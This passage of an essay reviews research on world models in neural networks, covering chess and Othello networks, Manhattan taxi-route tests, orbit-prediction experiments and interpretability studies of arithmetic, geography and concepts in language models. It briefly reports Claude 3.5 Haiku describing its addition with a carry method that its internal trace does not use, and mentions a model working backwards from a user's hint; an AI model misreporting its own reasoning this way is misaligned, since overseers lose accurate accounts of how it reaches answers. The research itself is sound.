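| 500,000 high-quality | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 million by the program Stockfish | 64.4 | 98.5 |
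| 16 million by people on Lichess | 48.1 | 95.1 |

On ordinary test games, every network trained on one of the three largest sets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time. Networks with this accuracy can still have serious gaps in their grasp of the rules. The next-move network trained on ten million random games made an error in 26% of games even when it played both sides itself.

Some of the successful attacks produced false endings rather than illegal moves. Against that same network, the main attack caused an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. No game in its training data ended early, so a false ending was clearly a mistake. False endings are less clearly mistakes for a network trained on human games. In the Lichess data, 70% of games ended early, usually after a blunder, so the network may be predicting that a player will resign.

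#### How data and objectives mattered

More training games made the networks harder to defeat. The type of game also mattered, but the low success rate against the next-move network trained on Lichess is misleading. When Balogh and Jelasity began the games with random moves instead of moves from the training data, the main attack's success rate rose from just under 40% to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60, so the network had been harder to defeat in familiar positions. It may also have won many games before the attacker could cause an error. Against an opponent that moved at random, its games lasted only about 50 further moves and 11% ended in an error, so most of the others probably ended in checkmate.

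Among the networks trained on ten million random games, learning all the legal moves increased the average length of a game under the main attack from 52 moves to 81. But among those trained on Stockfish and Lichess games, it made the attack succeed far more often. Many of these networks broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. A network that gives every legal move the same probability does not favor winning moves, so its games are more likely to last that long. Some of its failures therefore have more to do with the length of the game than with the position on the board.

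Training a network to report the board made the probes almost perfect but hardly changed how often the attacks succeeded. With ten million random games, the main attack succeeded 97.2% of the time without this extra training and 97.6% with it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in predicting moves.

That conclusion seems too strong. Their probes read only the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into a choice of move. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues got their best results by changing the network's representation of the board from the fourth layer onwards. A similar intervention in the middle layers of the chess networks would be a fairer test. Still, the results show that adding an accurate report of the board to a network's training doesn't ensure that its moves are legal.

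### From board games to general text

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained to predict tokens can't represent the state behind them. But it doesn't show that a chatbot has a comparable model of cars and car washes, because Othello is an unusually favourable case in several ways.

A list of Othello moves determines the position on the board, while the car wash question leaves out where the car is. Every training game also uses the same kind of board, so keeping track of it helps the network with almost every prediction. General text covers millions of subjects, and tracking a car's location accurately would rarely help predict the next word.

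Size also matters, though its effect on language models is unclear. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* warns that the network may be much too large for its task, which gives it room to store many separate rules. A language model has far more to learn for its size, so it might rely more on general procedures. It might equally learn only rough rules for situations that its training data seldom describe.

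*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) points out that probes are hard to transfer from one network to another. It proposes judging the chess positions a model outputs instead, including whether they preserve the properties of the real game. This would work on commercial models, but it would show only whether a model can report the state correctly, not whether it uses that state when answering a different question.

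In Othello, the legal moves always depend on the board, so the network never has to determine whether the board is relevant. To answer a misleading prompt like the car wash question, a model has to determine which facts about the situation are relevant.

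## Networks that predict taxi routes and planetary orbits

Researchers found Othello-GPT's board by looking inside the network. A network's answers can also show whether it has a coherent model of its world. Somebody who knows a city's streets can give the same directions from a corner whichever way she got there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests based on this idea and applied them to networks trained to predict taxi routes through Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, but every network did badly on at least one test.

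### A street map as a finite automaton

Both tests need a world that is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning that it has a finite list of states and a rule $\delta$ that determines the next state, $\delta(q, a)$, from the current state $q$ and a symbol $a$. A symbol that isn't allowed in the current state leads to a permanent "reject" state.

The map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each linking one intersection to the next. The symbols are eight compass directions. N takes the taxi to the next intersection if a street leads north from its current one, and is illegal otherwise. The state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, because a ride may end only at the destination. This gives $4{,}580^2 + 1$ states, or about 21 million, including one for the end of the ride.

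Each training example gives the origin, the destination and the list of turns. Vafa and colleagues made three sets of routes and trained a separate network on each:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes that are shortest after some streets have become randomly longer, to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes made of random legal turns, with the last corner as the destination.

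The first network has 89 million parameters and the other two have 1.5 billion each. On new pairs of origin and destination, 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

### Why legal moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has fully recovered the automaton if it always gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal move. They also show that a network can come very close to this standard and have learned nothing. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, in which two players drop discs until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column isn't full.

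Suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high, and a program picks one of the seven at random every time. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of those 1,001 possibilities makes it full. The share of positions with no full column is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

The program is certain to make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it takes no account of the board.

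Legal moves are better evidence of a world model in Manhattan than in this game. An average intersection has about two exits, so a random choice among eight directions would be legal only about 27% of the time. A network whose moves are nearly always legal must have learned a lot about the streets. But many intersections have the same exits, so the network could still fail to distinguish between them.

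### Compression and distinction

Two corners can allow the same next turn, and even the same next five turns. But if they are different states, some longer series of turns must be legal from one and illegal from the other, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s. The tests therefore check whole continuations of a route.

The compression test uses two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers have the network generate 30 continuations of the first route, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1%. They then check whether it also gives each of those turns a probability above 1% after the second route. The pair scores one if every continuation passes and zero otherwise. The network's score is the average over many pairs.

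The distinction test uses two routes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that end in different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $D_m$ be the set of continuations that the network accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network detects:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}.$$

Precision is the share of the differences in the network's own predictions that are real.

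A network needs to pass both tests. The random Connect-4 program treats all positions alike, so it would have perfect compression but zero recall.

### What the taxi networks learned

These are the results for the three networks, with the share of valid routes when random detours interrupt the ride:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with no detours | Valid with detours on 1% of turns | Valid with detours on 10% of turns | Valid with detours on 75% of turns |
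|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks did well on older tests. Close to 100% of their most likely next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current corner from each network at least 91% of the time.

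To create detours, the researchers sometimes replace the network's choice at a turn with a random legal turn, and the network has to find its way from there. The shortest-path training routes have about 38 turns on average, so with detours on 1% of turns, about a third of rides would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour seems to have ruined most of the rides that had one. This network had been excellent at finding the shortest route, but apparently only from places that a shortest route would have taken it to.

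Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from 6,400 rides generated by the random-walk network. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new street only when a ride included an impossible turn. The resulting map has some streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need a flyover. To test whether scattered mistakes could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate. The map from those rides looked much more like Manhattan.

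### Othello games and seating puzzles

A network can pass both tests with the right training data. Vafa and colleagues tested the two versions of Othello-GPT, checking whether different openings that lead to the same board allow the same continuations. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When they replaced 10% of the championship version's moves with other legal ones, only 5% of its games were valid, compared with 97% for the random-game version.

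Random routes and random games include many situations that sensible drivers and good players would never get into, so a network trained on them has to learn which moves are legal in those situations too. Ordinary text is probably more like championship games, since it seldom describes situations such as someone arriving at a car wash without a car.

The researchers adapted the tests for large language models by using a puzzle about three people in three seats. The models read statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" and judge whether a further statement could also be true. A state is the set of seatings that the statements so far allow, so two different lists of statements can lead to the same state.

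| Model | Solved the full puzzle | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

(The researchers write that no model's compression score is above 40%, which doesn't match the 0.53 they list for Qwen.)

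GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole seating, but it often gave different verdicts on the same further statement when the earlier statements were worded differently. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of lists, and a model failed the pair if its two verdicts differed on any of them. If disagreement was equally likely for each statement, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean that its two verdicts agreed about 73% of the time. That is a lot of inconsistency when only six seatings are possible, especially as the models could write out their reasoning first.

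All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and none were trained to reason in long chains of thought, as reasoning models now are. Nobody seems to have published results on this puzzle for current models.

### How strict the tests are

The compression test is strict on long routes. If every continuation had the same chance $c$ of passing, the random-walk network's score of 0.50 would imply $c^{30} = 0.5$, or $c \approx 0.977$. A network could therefore treat two routes alike in almost 98 of 100 continuations, many of them dozens of turns long, and get the same score as one that fails completely on half the pairs.

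The 1% threshold matters too. In a smaller sample, the random-walk network had these scores at different thresholds:

| Minimum probability for a turn to count | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network has an incoherent world model, whatever the threshold. This is fair for the two networks trained on shortest paths, whose recall never rose above 0.34, but seems too harsh for the network trained on random walks, which did fairly well on all three measures at a threshold of 0.01%.

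Another problem is that the tests treat "legal" and "likely" as the same thing. A network trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, but the recall score penalises it for this. Its compression score of 0.10 is harder to explain this way, because the shortest route from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. For the noisy routes, the best way onward does depend partly on the earlier turns, because they give clues about where the traffic is. The best possible predictor would use those clues and might score lower as a result.

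Nobody gave these tests to people, so it isn't clear that a good driver would pass. A driver who meets a closed road can see the street signs, while the network receives only a list of turns. Few drivers could sit in the back with their eyes shut, listen to 60 turns and then say which exits the next corner has. People's mental maps also contain large errors. Many people wrongly think that San Diego is west of Reno, because California is west of Nevada, but they can still drive around both states. Anybody with a paper map, however, could follow the 60 turns with a finger and get the exits right. So the tests are a reasonable standard for an explicit world model, but a very high one for an implicit model.

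### The map inside the random-walk network

The most detailed reply came from Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), who examined the internals of the same random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they argue that the network has a highly faithful map and makes mistakes because it loses track of its current position on that map.

The researchers first computed a pattern for each intersection by averaging the network's activations there over many rides and subtracting the overall average. On new rides, they could identify the taxi's intersection by finding the pattern closest to the current activations. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

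To check that the network uses these patterns, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two corners, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi was at $X$, they changed the activations $h$ at the eleventh of the 48 layers:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X,$$

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the patterns for the two corners. In a set of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used random intersections instead.

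The evidence for streets is good but less complete. The researchers inserted the pattern for a corner, gave the network a turn, and checked which other pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next corner grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also has what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi kept to real streets, but the share of the longest rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

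#### Why it still makes impossible turns

The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections mostly share 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Usually the pattern for the current intersection dominates. When it weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can take over, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This may also explain why the reconstructed map was so odd, since these errors follow the streets of another intersection and random errors would not.

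The overlap does less harm than it might, because corners with the same exits tend to have similar patterns. If the network confuses two such corners, its next turn is still legal, and the patterns for its recent positions often help it recover.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network had the most trouble tracking the taxi's position when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of rides in their version of the map test, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the real streets. Test rides started a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with nine in training.

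The same weakness affects the compression test. Of the 146 pairs of routes examined, 94 failed. In all 146, the network's activations gave the correct corner at the end of both routes, so the errors must have come during the continuation. Moving the destination further away while keeping the same routes lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17.

This is strong evidence that a confused map drawn from a network's answers doesn't prove that its internal map is confused. But losing its place doesn't seem to be the network's only problem. When the researchers also strengthened the pattern for the correct corner after every move, the share of rides that kept to real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours from 63% to 72%. Perhaps the intervention was too crude to fix everything. Still, a person with a good map who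 was told their location at every intersection would do better, and wouldn't get confused because the destination was 32 blocks away instead of nine.

The reply also doesn't work for the other two networks. By the same measure, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one. The shortest-path network therefore has a poor map even though it found the shortest route 97% of the time, while the network that took random routes has a good map.

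#### Changing the training objective

Other researchers have tried to get better maps by changing how the network learns. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can access every earlier token, so ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage it to keep a compact summary of the situation. Their method, NextLat, also trains the network to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token. This is similar to the prediction LeCun recommends, but it needs no data beyond the ordinary sequences.

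Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks, one with NextLat and one without. NextLat raised the share of street connections they could read correctly from 82% to 95%. It changed behaviour much less, raising the compression score from 0.52 to 0.56 and success with detours from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several tokens at once improved compression and robustness to detours. But its detours affected only 1% of turns, a rate the original random-walk network already handled almost perfectly.

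### What a network learns from a few new examples

A second paper from Vafa's group tests how a network learns something new. If you tell somebody who knows a city that there is an umbrella shop on a certain corner, she will expect to find it there whichever way she comes. Somebody who has only memorised routes may connect the shop with one route and not expect to see it on another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version of this an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. (Despite the name, this kind of probe doesn't read a network's activations.)

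For a world with a finite number of states, the probe works as follows:

1. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They train the network a little further on 100 sequences with the labels of the states they lead to.
3. They have it predict the labels of other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and look for patterns in the predictions.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m(x)$ the label that the network predicts. The first measure, respecting state, is how often the network gives two sequences the same label when they lead to the same state:

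$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big).$$

The second, distinguishing state, is how often it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different states:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. As with compression and distinction, a network can score well on one measure by doing something useless, such as giving every sequence the same label.

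One test world is a line with five positions, where the only moves are left, right and stay. A transformer always chose a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for recognizing when two sequences of moves lead to the same position and 0.68 for recognizing when they lead to different ones. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the network's design makes a difference even in a tiny world.

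In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning the game had not helped at all. But it did help with more natural tasks. After further training to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one with no previous training. It must have learned something useful about the board from the games, even though it didn't generalise random labels in the way the probe requires.

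Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tend to treat two different boards alike if both allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong without changing the legal moves. They think this suggests that the networks recover just enough of the board to determine the legal moves. The taxi network similarly groups corners by their exits, but it still has a separate pattern for nearly every corner. A tendency to group states this way therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks the finer detail.

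### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The group's best-known experiment is about planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The force between a planet and the sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

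where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of coordinates. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Many of the forces it predicted for the rest had the wrong direction or strength.

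For a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five different samples. It found five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

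Three of the five didn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers say the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation is that the network has no law. The program always returns a formula, so if the predictions follow no rule, it will fit the noise in each sample with a different formula.

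The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the method that succeeded had the planet's mass as an input, while the network received only positions. It couldn't infer the mass from these, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall equally fast. The researchers partly compensated by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit. The unknown masses can't explain the whole result, though. In a further experiment, the researchers used pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the orbits, and the formula was still wrong ($F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$). The network also failed the test on our solar system, where they scaled the forces so that the masses cancelled out.

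#### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins are no more related than distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout of the tokens' positions reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't compute the distance in Newton's law. However, they looked only at the network's input tokens, and a network that predicts positions so accurately may well work out distances in a later layer.

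Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stop small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues say the networks using 100 positions have a Keplerian world model and those using two have a Newtonian one.

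The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that can use only two positions has to compute something very close to the force, or it can't predict the next position. The researchers also didn't intervene on the force to see whether the prediction changed, or repeat Vafa's test by training their networks to predict forces. Their solar systems had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, which makes the law easier to learn.

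The Keplerian result is more relevant to the dispute. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits better than the one given two, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a network only to predict orbits therefore encourages it to learn ellipses rather than forces. A network that learns ellipses still has a world model by the broad definition, since it represents the orbit and predicts how the planet will move along it. On Mitchell's scale, that model is an orrery rather than a simulator. Liu and colleagues think that only a Newtonian model would generalise to radically new situations, but they describe this as speculation.

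### Trying the force test on chatbots

The taxi and orbit networks are all small by current standards, and each was trained on a single kind of sequence. A large language model is trained on physics textbooks as well as tables of numbers, so failures in these networks are weak evidence of what it has learned.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't train these models further, so they put the data in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the strength at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The formulas that fitted them were simpler than those from the orbit network, but still not Newton's law.

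The task is easy for anyone who recognises it. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force multiplied by $r^2$ is always the same number. One known force gives that number, and dividing it by $r^2$ gives each of the other 449 forces. However, the prompt called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention forces. It also required the models to write out all 450 values, which created many chances for arithmetic errors. With only five solar systems, the test can't separate these possible causes of failure.

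All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so ignorance of the law doesn't explain their failure. The prompt even described them as physics experts and the planet as orbiting the sun. As with the car wash, they may have failed to recognise that a familiar fact applied. Adding one sentence to the prompt to say that the outcomes are gravitational forces would test this. If the predictions became accurate, the models could apply the law but hadn't recognised that they needed it.

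## What has been found inside large language models

Researchers have traced how language models carry out narrow abilities, such as adding two numbers or naming a capital city. They can't compare a whole chatbot with a known map or physical law, as they could with the taxi and orbit networks, because nobody has a complete description of everything its training text is about.

### Two accounts of addition

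Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", to be completed without writing any working. To find which parts of the network matter, they replaced the activations of one part at a time with activations from a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer there, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) are enough to answer correctly.

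Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether the first number is even. The prompt "226 − 68 =" fits several patterns at once, and their small effects add up to make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern.

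They also switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. Each answer depends on several patterns, so a model often still answers correctly without one of them.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", much like the local rules in Othello-GPT, rather than a general algorithm or a memory of individual sums. This would explain why Llama 3 8B sometimes gets easy sums wrong. In those cases, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, even though the sums matched more of the relevant neurons on average than the sums it got right.

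These models read a number such as 226 as one token, so they don't receive the separate digits that the school method needs. The researchers accept that a model that reads digits one at a time might add differently.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked at addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same tracing method that caught the model working backwards from a user's hint. For 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once:

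1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "near 92".
2. The other path finds the last digit. It uses a memorised entry for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. In general, numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. If $r$ is the rough estimate and $s$ the true sum, the nearest number to $r$ with the right last digit is therefore $s$ whenever

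$$|r - s| < 5.$$

Here the estimate is off by only 3. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

So two crude rules can together form an exact method if the estimate is always good enough. The distinction between heuristics and algorithms is therefore less sharp than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace contains nothing like it. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

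The model can also use its memorised entry for 6 plus 9 in very different contexts, including text with no plus sign. In one list of references, it had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

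### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas reaches "Austin" by two routes. One goes through a pattern in the activations for Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and the other is a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas pattern and replaced it with the California pattern from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the shortcut, its answer wouldn't have changed to the capital of California.

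This is good evidence that a language model can infer a fact nobody has stated and use it in the next step without writing anything down. The car wash question requires the same kind of step. But the researchers say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose to present the successes. The results therefore don't show how often the model reasons this way.

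### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2. They gave the model the names of nearly 40,000 places, saved its activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes on those activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York, and trained similar probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when news headlines appeared.

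A successful probe doesn't necessarily mean that the network has a map. Suppose the network only labels each place with its country. The researchers give the probe the true coordinates during its own training, so it could learn to put everything labelled "France" in the middle of France. The geography would then be in the probe. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained further probes with a whole country, state, century or other block left out, and tested them on the missing block. They measured the error as the share of places (or people, works and so on) whose predicted position was closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 2 70B:

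| Names | Fit of the probe ($R^2$) | Error with the block included | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| US places | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York places | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The probe's predictions of dates hardly got worse. Its predictions of places got noticeably worse but, except in New York, stayed much better than chance. When a country was missing from the probe's training data, the probe tended to put places there in the right direction but not at the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into ours. They admit that the network might instead have labels for regions that don't follow national borders.

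Their clearest intervention used a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity rises or falls with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed this neuron's activity at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. The neuron can therefore affect an answer about dates, but this doesn't show that the model uses its map whenever a question involves distance.

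The probes also did worse when ten random tokens came before a name. Irrelevant text can therefore make the information harder to read from the network, as well as affect how the model uses it.

All this amounts to a map on Mitchell's scale. Gurnee and Tegmark agree that it isn't a model of causes and effects, and they only conjecture that it forms part of one.

### Who has what in a story

Following a story, unlike mapping cities, requires keeping track of changes. Li, Nye and Andreas (the same Jacob Andreas whose scale Mitchell uses) tested whether two older models, BART and T5, do this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). One set of texts lists what several beakers contain and then describes a series of changes. The researchers' probe tests whether propositions such as "the second beaker has two green" are true at the end, using only the activations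 for the words that gave the beaker's original contents. It can succeed only if the model has updated those activations. When the researchers edited the activations, the text that the models generated changed in predictable ways.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt have since proposed using propositional probes to monitor what a language model represents about the situation in its prompt. When a prompt is misleading, such a monitor could help show whether the model failed to represent the facts or represented them and still answered wrongly.

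A probe for one beaker doesn't show that the model keeps a record of all of them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for a complete record in Llama 3.1 70B, using texts about seven boxes that hold up to three objects each. The probes couldn't consistently read the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the last token. This supports Marcus's claim that language models don't maintain an up-to-date record of the facts, at least not in one place. But a transformer can use any earlier token, so it may be able to work out a box's contents when asked. A model that works this way will lack a fact if nothing in the question prompts it to work that fact out.

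### Concepts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic's researchers in July 2026, is the most relevant study so far of how explicit a model's knowledge is. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude.

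They began by finding, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point, immediately or later. (Strictly, they did this for tokens.) Let $h_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ the activations at the last layer for the token at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers computed

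$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

which measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, on average over 1,000 texts. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to talk about, rather than what it is about to say in one particular text. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the table that the model uses to turn its final activations into tokens gives one pattern for each token. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives.

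For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. In a test on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

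Swapping the middle step had its effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the concept "spider" before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the pattern for "spider" includes part of the pattern for "8" and the swap therefore changed the answer directly.

#### One change, several answers

The Dallas experiment changed the answer to one question. The workspace study also tested whether several kinds of question use the same representation. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the correct ones for China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most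 failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present before the swap.

Other tasks don't use these representations at all. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the network must also have had the information in another form, which the swap didn't affect.

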